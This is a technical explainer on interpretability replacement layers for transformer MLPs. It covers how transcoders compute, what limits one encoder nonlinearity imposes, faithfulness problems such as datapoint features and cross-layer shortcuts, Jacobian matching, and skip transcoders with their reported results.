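# Replacement layers for transformer MLPs that go beyond one encoder nonlinearity

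## What a transcoder computes and what one nonlinearity leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in terms a person can follow and check. In language models, one of the hardest parts to describe this way is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple computing units, or neurons, repeated through the network's layers. Researchers often train a second layer, called a replacement layer, to imitate the MLP from input to output, and study that layer instead. The most common kind is the transcoder, which is much wider than the MLP, has only a few units active at a time, and applies a single nonlinear step between two linear maps.

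This simplicity is very useful in practice because the influence of one unit on another reduces to a multiplication. But the MLP in a current language model does more than one thresholding step can copy, and the difference ends up either in an unexplained remainder or in a great many very narrow units. Several groups have therefore proposed richer replacement layers. The transcoder's own algebra is the easiest place to see what they are trying to recover.

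### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received:

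x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier parts of the model have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Older MLPs multiply the input by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiply by a second matrix. Most current models use a gated linear unit (GLU) instead, which has three matrices. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several versions for transformers, with two-thirds as many hidden units to keep the parameter count equal. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), one of those versions has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the layer as

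MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function σ is a smoothed threshold that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each neuron thus takes two readings of x, a gate reading g and an "up" reading u, and its activation is σ(g)·u. It then adds that multiple of its own output direction, a column of W_down, to the result.

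Neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions must then overlap, so reading one feature picks up interference from others. This interference is manageable if few features are present at once. A wide, sparsely active layer is meant to undo superposition by giving each concept its own unit.

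### The transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define the transcoder by two equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of W_enc is the encoder of feature i, the direction it reads from, and column i of W_dec is its decoder, the direction it writes to. The number z_i is the feature's activation. Training minimizes

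‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term penalizes any difference from the true MLP output. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Many later transcoders keep the same overall structure but replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which passes a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold, or with TopK, which keeps the k largest values.

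Each MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a public transcoder for one of the model's layers with about 262,000 features, of which an average of 47 were active per token. This average is the transcoder's L0. The usual measure of a transcoder's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's true output.

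### Why circuit tracing adopted it

In circuit tracing, an analyst tries to work out which features caused which others, and finally the output, on a given prompt. Before transcoders, the natural features to use came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have the same form as transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input. An SAE describes what a vector contains but leaves the MLP in place, so the influence of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it still depends on the MLP's derivative, which changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters to some later feature on one prompt. That measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature would have the same effect on other prompts.

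A transcoder takes the MLP out of the path. A later feature t computes its pre-activation, the value before the threshold, as the dot product of its encoder e_t with the residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum, and an earlier feature s put the term z_s d_s into it, the share due to s is

edge(s → t) = z_s × (d_s · e_t)

If s has activation 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the edge is 1.2. On another prompt s might have activation 5, and the edge would be 2.0, but the dot product would still be 0.4 because it depends only on the weights.

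The formula holds only if two other nonlinear steps between the features are frozen. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) fixes, at their observed values on the prompt, the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the denominators by which the model rescales its vectors. Everything between s and t is then linear. Where the path runs through attention, d_s is multiplied by a fixed matrix before the dot product with e_t. The result is an attribution graph, with active features as nodes and these influences as edges. The computation needed to build it grows only linearly with the number of active features.

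The transcoder has its own nonlinearity, but it is less of an obstacle than the MLP's. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who developed transcoders for the same purpose, argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that sparsity makes the individual units interpretable. The threshold is then inside a node that a person can label, and the connections between nodes keep the same weight across inputs.

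Shi and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the later feature is active and omits its threshold, so a positive edge does not establish that s made t fire. The formula also describes the transcoder's weights, and it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder is a good approximation. It is also unsettled how much accuracy transcoders lose in exchange for this convenience. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas Shi and colleagues cite results from Google's Gemma Scope project in which transcoders did worse than SAEs on MLP outputs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning could explain the disagreement.

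### The error node

No trained transcoder reproduces its MLP exactly, so circuit tracing records the difference MLP(x) − TC(x) on a given prompt and adds it back as a constant vector. The patched model then gives the same outputs as the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

In the attribution graph, this correction appears as an error node. The node has outgoing edges, since the missing vector influences later features like any other term in the residual stream, but it has no incoming edges and no interpretation. Suppose feature t receives 1.2 from s, 0.4 from a second feature and 2.4 from error nodes. Its pre-activation is 4.0. The two features account for 40% of that, and the other 60% can't be traced back past the error nodes.

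Error nodes can make a graph unusable. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, which the model refused to provide. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. That prompt was unusual, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organizations, report that in many cases error nodes are too common for the important circuits to be traceable.

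*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure the damage. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels entirely through non-error nodes. The replacement score is much stricter because losses multiply along a path. If 78% of the influence is explained at each of four successive steps, only 37% is explained from end to end. Ameisen and colleagues report the same two values for ordinary transcoders on an example prompt, with a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to the outputs of several MLPs and so shorten the paths, scored 0.80 and 0.61.

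Neither score measures accuracy alone. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* comparison, the transcoder with the worst FVU had the second-best replacement score because it had 452 active features per token, while the others had a budget of 360, and more features provide more routes for influence. A replacement with very small error may still lack what Olah (2025) calls mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it computes its output in the same way as the original.

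### No products while the active set stays the same

Part of the error comes from finite training and finite width. Part of it has to do with the form of the layer. Let A be the set of features active on an input x. As long as A does not change, every ReLU in it passes its value straight through, and the transcoder reduces to

TC(x) = Σ_{i in A} d_i (e_i · x + b_i) + b_dec

This is an affine function of x, a fixed matrix times x plus a constant, so it cannot compute the product of two quantities in x.

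When a GLU neuron's gate reading g is well above zero, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g·u, the product of two linear readings of the input x. Its gradient is then approximately u·w_gate + g·w_up, where w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two reading directions. The direction to which the neuron is most sensitive therefore changes with the input, whereas a transcoder feature is always most sensitive to its encoder direction.

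A transcoder can still approximate a product by switching features on and off. For two quantities p and q, the single feature ReLU(p + q − 1) equals pq whenever each is 0 or 1. But at p = q = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, and at p = 3, q = 0 it gives 2 instead of 0. More features can reduce the error. The product equals ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)², and straight segments can approximate each square. Segments of length h leave an error of up to h²/4 in the square, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many segments. If one ReLU supplies each bend, every ReLU whose bend the input has passed stays active, so L0 rises with the width. The alternative is a separate narrow feature for each combination of values, like the lookup-table features for addition that *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* describes.

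Ameisen and colleagues derive a related restriction on when a feature can fire, which they call the parallelogram constraint. Suppose a feature should detect that two digits add up to 5. Its pre-activation is the sum of a number from the first digit, a number from the second, and perhaps a constant. The pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If the pre-activation is positive for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which adds up to 5.

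Two readings are enough to avoid this limit. Suppose the input contains the digits a and b as plain magnitudes, along with a constant, and a GLU neuron has the gate reading a + b − 4 and the up reading 6 − a − b. With SiLU as σ, the neuron's activation is about 0.73 when the sum is 5, zero when the sum is 4 or 6, and negative for every other whole-number sum. Real models store numbers in more complicated ways, so the example shows only what a single gated unit can do.

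It is less clear how much models use this ability. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strongly active GLU neurons tend to respond along one direction, the sum or the difference of their two reading directions, because g and u are then similar in size. In that regime a neuron looks much like a transcoder feature with a fixed encoder, except that doubling the input roughly quadruples its output, while a ReLU without a bias would only double.

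### No more dimensions than active features

The other limit would remain even if no MLP ever multiplied anything. Differentiating the affine formula gives the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs:

J_TC(x) = Σ_{i in A} d_i e_iᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix that maps change along one input direction to change along one output direction. The rank of the sum cannot exceed the number of terms, so on any token the transcoder's output can change in at most as many dimensions as there are active features, a bound that Lindsey, Chen and colleagues also state. The MLP's Jacobian has one such term for every neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, there are 10,240 terms in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so the form of the layer does not prevent the Jacobian from having full rank.

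The gap is large in practice. The table uses figures from Shabalin and Piotrowski for public transcoders about two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column shows the average rank bound as a share of the residual stream's dimensions.

| Model | Residual-stream dimensions | Transcoder features | L0 | L0 / dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 262k | 45 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 262k | 47 | 1.8% |
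| Gemma 3 4B, denser version | 2,560 | 262k | 154 | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 262k | 41 | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 | 164k | 44 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131k | 53 | 1.3% |

On a token with 47 active features in Gemma 3 4B, changing the input along at least 2,513 of its 2,560 independent directions has no effect on the transcoder's output until some feature crosses its threshold. Adding features to the dictionary does not lower this minimum, because it depends on how many features are active. Across the Gemma 3 transcoders with low L0, the number of active features stays in the forties while the models become almost five times wider, so the minimum share of directions with no effect grows with scale.

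A low rank would do little harm if the MLP itself responded strongly in only a few directions. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the highest cosine similarity that any matrix of rank L0, the number of active transcoder features, can have with the MLP's Jacobian. At rank 47, this ceiling would be about 0.14 if the MLP were equally sensitive in all 2,560 directions, and it rises as the sensitivity concentrates. They then kept only the L0 most active neurons of the MLP, which puts the same bound on the rank. In late layers, the neurons reached most of the ceiling similarity, and the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons. Much of the transcoders' mismatch in those layers must therefore have a cause other than the rank limit.

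The product limit and the rank limit also need different fixes. Adding a fixed dense matrix alongside the transcoder could raise the Jacobian to full rank, but the layer would still be affine wherever the set of active features is constant. Features that multiply two readings of the input would supply the missing products, but if each feature still writes to a single direction, the Jacobian's rank cannot exceed the number of active features.

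### Three questions for a richer layer

A transcoder's only nonlinearity is a threshold that each feature applies to a single linear function of the input. A new layer improves on this if it recovers any other nonlinearity, such as a product, a choice among whole linear maps, or a computation in several steps.

A lower FVU is desirable, but the reduction may come only from moving the missing output from the error node into a dense component that is just as hard to interpret, or from using more active units.

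In a transcoder, the influence of one feature on another is linear once the analyst holds fixed the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and, inside the layer, only the set of active features. If a layer multiplies two readings of its input, the analyst must also hold one of the two factors at its observed value (a frozen gate). The edges between features then leave out whatever produced that factor.

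## Why low error does not show that the mechanism is the same

The loss that trains a transcoder compares its output with the MLP's, but not how the two compute it. Different procedures can give the same results, as different sorting algorithms return the same list. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) examines how accuracy can differ from mechanistic faithfulness.

This problem mostly doesn't affect SAEs, because an SAE only has to give a readable description that reconstructs a vector. A transcoder replaces a computation, and an analyst who traces a circuit through it assumes that its connections match the model's. If they don't, the explanation can fit the training data and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Olah considers this more serious than a lack of simplicity, where a replacement captures the right mechanism but splits it into more pieces than necessary.

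A transcoder has only one nonlinear step in which to reproduce the output of one MLP, which leaves little room for its mechanism to differ from the MLP's. Olah built a toy model showing that a transcoder can still produce the right output by a different mechanism.

### The absolute-value model

The true layer in the toy model replaces every coordinate of its input with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

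y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each coordinate in the training data has a fixed chance of being active. Active coordinates take random values between −1 and 1, and the others are zero. A transcoder trained on this data learns the true neurons almost exactly. Olah's sparsity penalty uses the tanh of the activations, which levels off for large values, so it comes closer to counting active features than the usual L1 penalty. With plain L1, the transcoders learned duplicate features.

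Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over, in about 5% of the training data. The true layer stayed the same and still had no unit for p. The transcoder, however, learned a new feature:

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Olah calls this a datapoint feature because it detects p and writes p. The transcoder also rotated the encoders of the three ordinary features that should handle p, so that they no longer fired on p.

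In an idealized version with λ = 1 and b = 2, where the first three coordinates are never negative, the datapoint feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). It is 1 at p and zero on any input with only one or two of these coordinates active. Suppose the rotated feature for the first coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern. All three are zero at p, and each is still correct when its coordinate is the only one of the three that is active. If active coordinates are rare, the error on the training data is small. But on the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), with zeros elsewhere, all four features are zero, so the replacement layer outputs zero, whereas the true layer outputs 0.6 in each of the first three coordinates.

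### Repetition and sparsity pressure

A datapoint feature can be correct. Language models probably memorize some data, and a transcoder should then have features for it. Olah gives two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorize something that the model did not: the data point must recur in the transcoder's training set, and the training must reward sparse activations.

At p, a single datapoint feature replaces the three active features that the true solution needs. If p makes up 5% of the data, using two fewer features there lowers the average L0 by 0.1. How much this reduces the loss depends on how often p appears multiplied by how heavily the loss penalizes activity. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

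To detect them, Olah scored how much of p a single feature wrote, beyond what it wrote to any one of the three coordinates. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and one that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing p in advance, which is rarely possible in a language model.

### What the Jacobian shows at the repeated point

The transcoder's output at p is correct, so its error there does not reveal the problem, but its derivatives do. Near p, each of the true layer's first three outputs depends only on the matching input, so the true Jacobian on these coordinates is the identity matrix. The datapoint feature's Jacobian is λ times a matrix of ones, because each output depends equally on all three inputs. If x₂ drops from 1 to 0.9, the true layer returns (1, 0.9, 1). In the idealized transcoder, the three rotated features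 stay inactive and the output is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Jacobian alignment expresses this comparison as a number. If A is the true layer's Jacobian at a data point and B is the replacement's, then

alignment = Σ A_ij B_ij / ( √(Σ A_ij²) · √(Σ B_ij²) )

where the sums run over all matrix entries. This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices after flattening each into one long vector. Lindsey and colleagues averaged it over data points to compare transcoders with sparse mixtures of linear transforms, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, who use the name Jacobian alignment, measured about 0.3 for a transcoder in one late layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the toy model, the alignment at p is 3 / (√3 × 3), or about 0.58, although the output error is zero.

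The value of λ cancels out of that calculation. Jacobian alignment is unaffected by overall scale or by a constant added to the output. A replacement whose derivatives were all twice the correct size would still score a perfect 1. A high score is therefore informative only alongside a low FVU.

Comparing weights directly is an unreliable test of mechanism because the same layer can have many sets of weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. These changes don't affect the Jacobian either. Only active neurons contribute to the Jacobian, so its values across many data points also reflect which neurons are active together.

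### Training on the derivatives

If a false mechanism produces the wrong Jacobian, training can penalize the difference. Olah calls this Jacobian matching and adds the following term to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²_F

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Computing it directly would be far too expensive. With 2,560 input and output dimensions, as in Gemma 3 4B, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah instead uses the fact that the sum equals an average over random vectors v:

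E_v [ K ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² ]

The product Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in the direction v, and a computer can calculate it without building J. If v is a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, each of its coordinates has an average square of 1/d, and products of different coordinates average to zero. On average, the squared length of Jv is therefore the sum of the squared entries of J divided by d, and setting K = d corrects for this. At p, the two Jacobians in the idealized example differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the exact penalty is 6. A single random direction gives an estimate between 3 and 12, with an average of 6 over all directions.

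Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) used the method earlier in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, training networks to match both the values and the derivatives of a target function. They also used random projections to avoid computing the full Jacobian. They wanted better predictions from less data. Matching derivatives reduced the test error on six of seven standard test functions. The exception was a very bumpy function, on which the method did worse until there was enough data to capture the bumps.

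In Olah's toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three coordinates of p remained slightly rotated. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) overstates the effect of the penalty, which it describes as forcing the transcoder to learn a procedure closer to the original. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can take any chosen values and derivatives at a finite set of points, so a perfect match on the training data does not determine what the network does elsewhere. In practice, limited width and the sparsity penalty rule out many such networks, but nobody has shown that they rule out all the misleading ones.

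Olah also warns that a transcoder can lower the penalty without learning the original mechanism. This resembles gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks, where training sometimes changes a model's gradients without making it more robust. A transcoder can do something similar with features that have large weights and very negative biases. At x = 1, the feature ReLU(10x − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 but a slope of 10. Three such features could cancel the wrong derivatives at p while the datapoint feature still produced the output. They would add very little to an L1 penalty, but L0 would be higher than for the faithful solution, because four features would be active instead of three. The tanh penalty helps for this reason, and Olah suggests a further penalty on each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

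Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong target. In a model with superposition, a single feature may be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to respond strongly in one direction, which belongs to the feature, and weakly in nine others, which are side effects of sharing neurons. A good replacement should leave those side effects out, so its alignment should stay below 1. We don't know how far below, so an alignment of 0.7, for example, is hard to interpret because the missing part could be interference or mechanism. Olah did not measure this pattern in the Jacobian, and asks readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence.

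### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further from the model's mechanism than an ordinary transcoder can, because its features also write to the outputs of later MLPs. This design was meant to let a concept that several layers build up together appear as one feature. But it also lets an early feature supply a result that the model computes only later, from intermediate values.

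*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this in a model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs that are each +1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

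The second MLP has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the other pair works the same way for c and d. The last neuron is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and the correct circuit is known.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, along with ordinary transcoders for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for the second MLP read only e, f, g and h and fired only when the answer was true, as it should. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. In one run, eight first-layer features produced all the outputs. Four of them each fired on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true,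 and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four fired when one of the XORs was false.

Setting e, f, g and h to zero between the layers makes the true model's answer zero on every input. It would not change the cross-layer transcoder's answer, because no active feature there reads those values. An attribution graph built from the transcoder would show the inputs leading directly to both the intermediate values and the answer, rather than leading to the answer through the intermediate values.

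The sparsity penalty encourages this because once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty. Under TopK, it adds nothing. Under the usual alternative, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors, so writing equally to four layers only doubles the penalty for writing to one, while using four separate features would quadruple it. One suggested fix is to penalize each layer's decoder separately, which would remove this advantage.

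However, the lookup table is an unusually attractive shortcut here because the toy model is so small. With two XORs, the table needs four features for the true cases, and the real circuit has five neurons. With ten XORs, the same kind of table would need 1,024 features for the true cases, while the two-step circuit would need only 21 neurons.

The evidence from language models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. They also traced how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software license with the word "sell". With ordinary transcoders, they found features for lists of present-tense verbs that also fired in unrelated text. The cross-layer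 transcoder had no such features, and its graph suggested pure memorization. The researchers acknowledge that either account could be correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary finding that, in two other public cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers resembled the model's own neurons least. But a feature that really was spread over several layers might show the same pattern.

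### The repeated point in a richer layer

The extra freedom in a more expressive replacement layer can help it match the original mechanism. For example, a unit with two readings of its input can copy a GLU neuron exactly. But the same kind of freedom can also improve the scores of a layer whose mechanism is wrong.

Suppose a unit replaces the datapoint feature in Olah's toy model. The unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 2 and then passes all three coordinates through unchanged. At p, its output is correct and its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the alignment rises from 0.58 to 1 with only one active unit. If the switch is instead a ReLU gate whose strength varies with the input, the gate's slope adds a matrix of ones to the Jacobian, and the alignment is 0.82. If an analyst freezes the gate, each output again depends only on the corresponding input.

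But the layer still has a special case for inputs near p, which the true layer does not. If the three ordinary features remain rotated, the new unit stays off for the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and the output is still zero. Neither the error nor the Jacobian at p shows this. A richer layer therefore also needs to be tested on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, and its gates need to be checked as carefully as the maps they switch on.

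## Skip transcoders: adding one dense linear path

A single extra matrix is enough to lift the transcoder's rank limit. It multiplies the layer's input and adds the result to the layer's output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call a transcoder with such a matrix a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

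Without the W_skip term, this is an ordinary transcoder. W_skip acts on every token, whichever features are active, and does not count toward the limit of k active features. A skip matrix would add only 6.6 million weights, or 0.5%, to the about 1.3 billion in the encoder and decoder of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with 262,000 features.

The skip path is motivated by the idea that MLPs may behave partly like a fixed linear map. An ordinary transcoder can imitate such a map only with features, each of which covers one input direction and takes up one of the k active places. Paulo and colleagues believe that the skip path removes this redundant work and frees the features to represent the rest of the MLP's behavior.

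### A fixed addition to every Jacobian

If A is the set of active features, the skip transcoder's Jacobian is

J(x) = W_skip + Σ_{i in A} d_i e_iᵀ

W_skip can have full rank, so J(x) can too, no matter how few features are active. In Gemma 3 4B, the skip path lets a change in any of the 2,560 input dimensions affect the output.

But W_skip is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare the Jacobians at two inputs x and x′:

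J(x) − J(x′) = Σ_{active only on x} d_i e_iᵀ − Σ_{active only on x′} d_i e_iᵀ

With 47 active features on each input, the skip transcoder's Jacobians at two inputs differ by a matrix of rank at most 94. In the MLP, all 10,240 neurons can change their slopes between the two inputs. The skip path therefore removes the limit on the Jacobian's rank but leaves a similar limit on the rank of its change between inputs.

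A skip path also recovers no products, because the layer is still affine for any fixed set of active features. It can still greatly reduce the error. Suppose an MLP multiplies two independent quantities p and q, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best affine approximation of pq is p/2 + q/2 − 1/4, which explains six-sevenths of the variance (an FVU of about 0.14), even though its slope in p is always 1/2 and the true slope is q. If p and q range from −1 to 1 instead, the best affine approximation is zero and explains none of the variance. How much a skip path helps with a product therefore depends on where the inputs are centered.

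### Accuracy with and without the path

Paulo and colleagues started training with W_dec and W_skip at zero and b_dec at the average MLP output, so the layer initially outputs that average for every input and has an FVU of 1. Training minimized only the squared error, over 8 billion tokens. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, they compared skip transcoders with ordinary transcoders and with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. They inserted each one into the model and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The table gives the results for layers with 32,768 features, along with two interpretability scores.

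| Pythia 160M | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase, k = 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Loss increase, k = 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Detection score, k = 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Detection score, k = 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Fuzzing score, k = 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Fuzzing score, k = 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |

The ordinary transcoders scored better than the SAEs on interpretability but damaged the model's predictions more. The skip transcoders were better than the SAEs on both counts. At k = 32, the skip path cut the increase in loss by about 40%. At k = 64, it cut the increase by 60%, but that figure is less trustworthy because the ordinary transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32. More active features should help, so the ordinary k = 64 transcoder may have trained badly.

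For larger models, the published results compare only SAEs and skip transcoders. Switching from an SAE to a skip transcoder reduced the loss increase from 0.49% to 0.43% in Pythia 410M, from 1.50% to 1.00% in Llama 3.2 1B, and from 1.60% to 0.53% in Gemma 2 2B. These figures combine the effect of the skip path with that of switching from an SAE to a transcoder, so we can't tell how much the path contributed.

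A loss increase of around 1% is also larger than it sounds. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M with a skip transcoder at k = 32. The model's loss rose to roughly that of an earlier checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. They expected that replacing parts of every MLP with written explanations would make the model unusable.

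### What the interpretability scores test

Paulo and colleagues argue, based on automated scores, that the skip path does not reduce interpretability. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 passages on which a feature fired and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge 50 other passages on which the feature fired and 50 on which it did not. The detection score measures how well it identified the passages where the feature was active, and the fuzzing score measures how well it judged whether highlighted words were the ones on which the feature fired. Guessing would score 50% on either test. The researchers repeated this for about 500 features per layer.

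The skip transcoders scored one to four percentage points higher than the ordinary transcoders, so the linear path did not make the features harder to explain. But the scores leave out W_skip, because it has no activations to explain. They could be the same even if W_skip produced 90% of a layer's output and the features produced 10%. The scores also cover only when a feature fires, not what it adds to the layer's output.

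Even for the features, a poor explanation can score well, because half the test passages contain the feature, whereas most features are inactive on any given token. In a harder test, Paulo and Belrose removed their skip transcoder's encoder and had a smaller Llama model predict every feature's activation from its written explanation. On average, it correctly predicted that an inactive feature was inactive about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, that leaves more than 6,500 false activations per token, compared with 32 real ones. They then rescaled the predictions so that each feature fired about as often as it should. Even so, the model containing the transcoder did only slightly better than it would have with every feature predicted inactive. The skip matrix stayed in place, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could explain it.

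Paulo and colleagues suggest examining W_skip through its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. Each term reads from one direction and writes to another, much like a feature without a threshold. Gemma 3 4B could have up to 2,560 terms, all active on every token. The reading directions must all be at right angles to each other, and so must the writing directions. In a model with superposition, the concepts' directions overlap, so most of those directions cannot match any one term.

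### Linear edges through an unlabelled path

In a circuit, the skip path is easy to calculate with. Suppose an earlier feature s writes the vector z_s d_s, and one layer with a skip matrix lies between s and a later feature t. With attention and normalization frozen as before, and leaving out any route through attention, the edge becomes

edge(s → t) = z_s × (d_s · e_t + (W_skip d_s) · e_t)

If s has activation 3 and the two dot products are 0.4 and 0.3, the direct route contributes 1.2 and the skip route 0.9, for a total of 2.1. Neither route requires a frozen gate. If several layers lie between s and t, d_s is multiplied by I + W_skip at each of them, where I is the identity matrix and W_skip is that layer's skip matrix. Ten such layers create 1,024 routes, but summing them takes only ten matrix multiplications.

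Building attribution graphs with skip transcoders requires one change to the usual software. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes the influence of every earlier node on a target with one backward pass, which stops at the output of each MLP. For a skip transcoder, the pass has to continue through W_skip. Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments, but they thought the skip path was unlikely to be an obstacle because existing methods can already handle linear skip connections.

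The resulting edge has the right size, but the graph doesn't show what happened along it. For example, W_skip could turn the direction for each of many countries into the direction for its capital. The graph would then contain an edge from a feature for France to a feature for Paris, with no node for the step that connects them. The residual stream can't hide such a step, because it passes each vector along unchanged. It is also an unlabelled linear path, which nobody tries to interpret, and Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a replacement for the MLP and its residual connection together.

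Sparsity pressure can also push computation into the path when it belongs in the features. Olah's toy layer uses two neurons to compute an absolute value. A skip transcoder can do it with a single feature:

|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x

At x = −0.6, no feature is active and the skip path supplies the whole output. At x = 0.6, the feature contributes 1.2 and the skip path subtracts 0.6. The output is always correct, and so is the Jacobian wherever it exists. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the layer has half as many active features on average, so training for sparsity would favor it. But an analyst looking only at the features would find nothing that handles negative inputs, and for positive inputs would see a contribution twice the true output.

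### Errors that pass through the matrix

The skip path is a partial improvement on the error node. The path's output is a linear function of the residual stream, so an analyst can divide it among the earlier nodes that wrote to the stream, but some of those are error nodes from earlier layers.

Suppose a feature receives 1.6 from other features and 2.4 from one layer's error node, and adding a skip path to that layer reduces the error node's contribution to 0.9. The skip path now supplies the other 1.5. If 0.9 of that comes from error nodes in earlier layers, only the remaining 0.6 is traceable, so the traceable total rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The untraceable total falls by only a quarter, from 2.4 to 1.8, although the layer's own error contribution falls by more than half.

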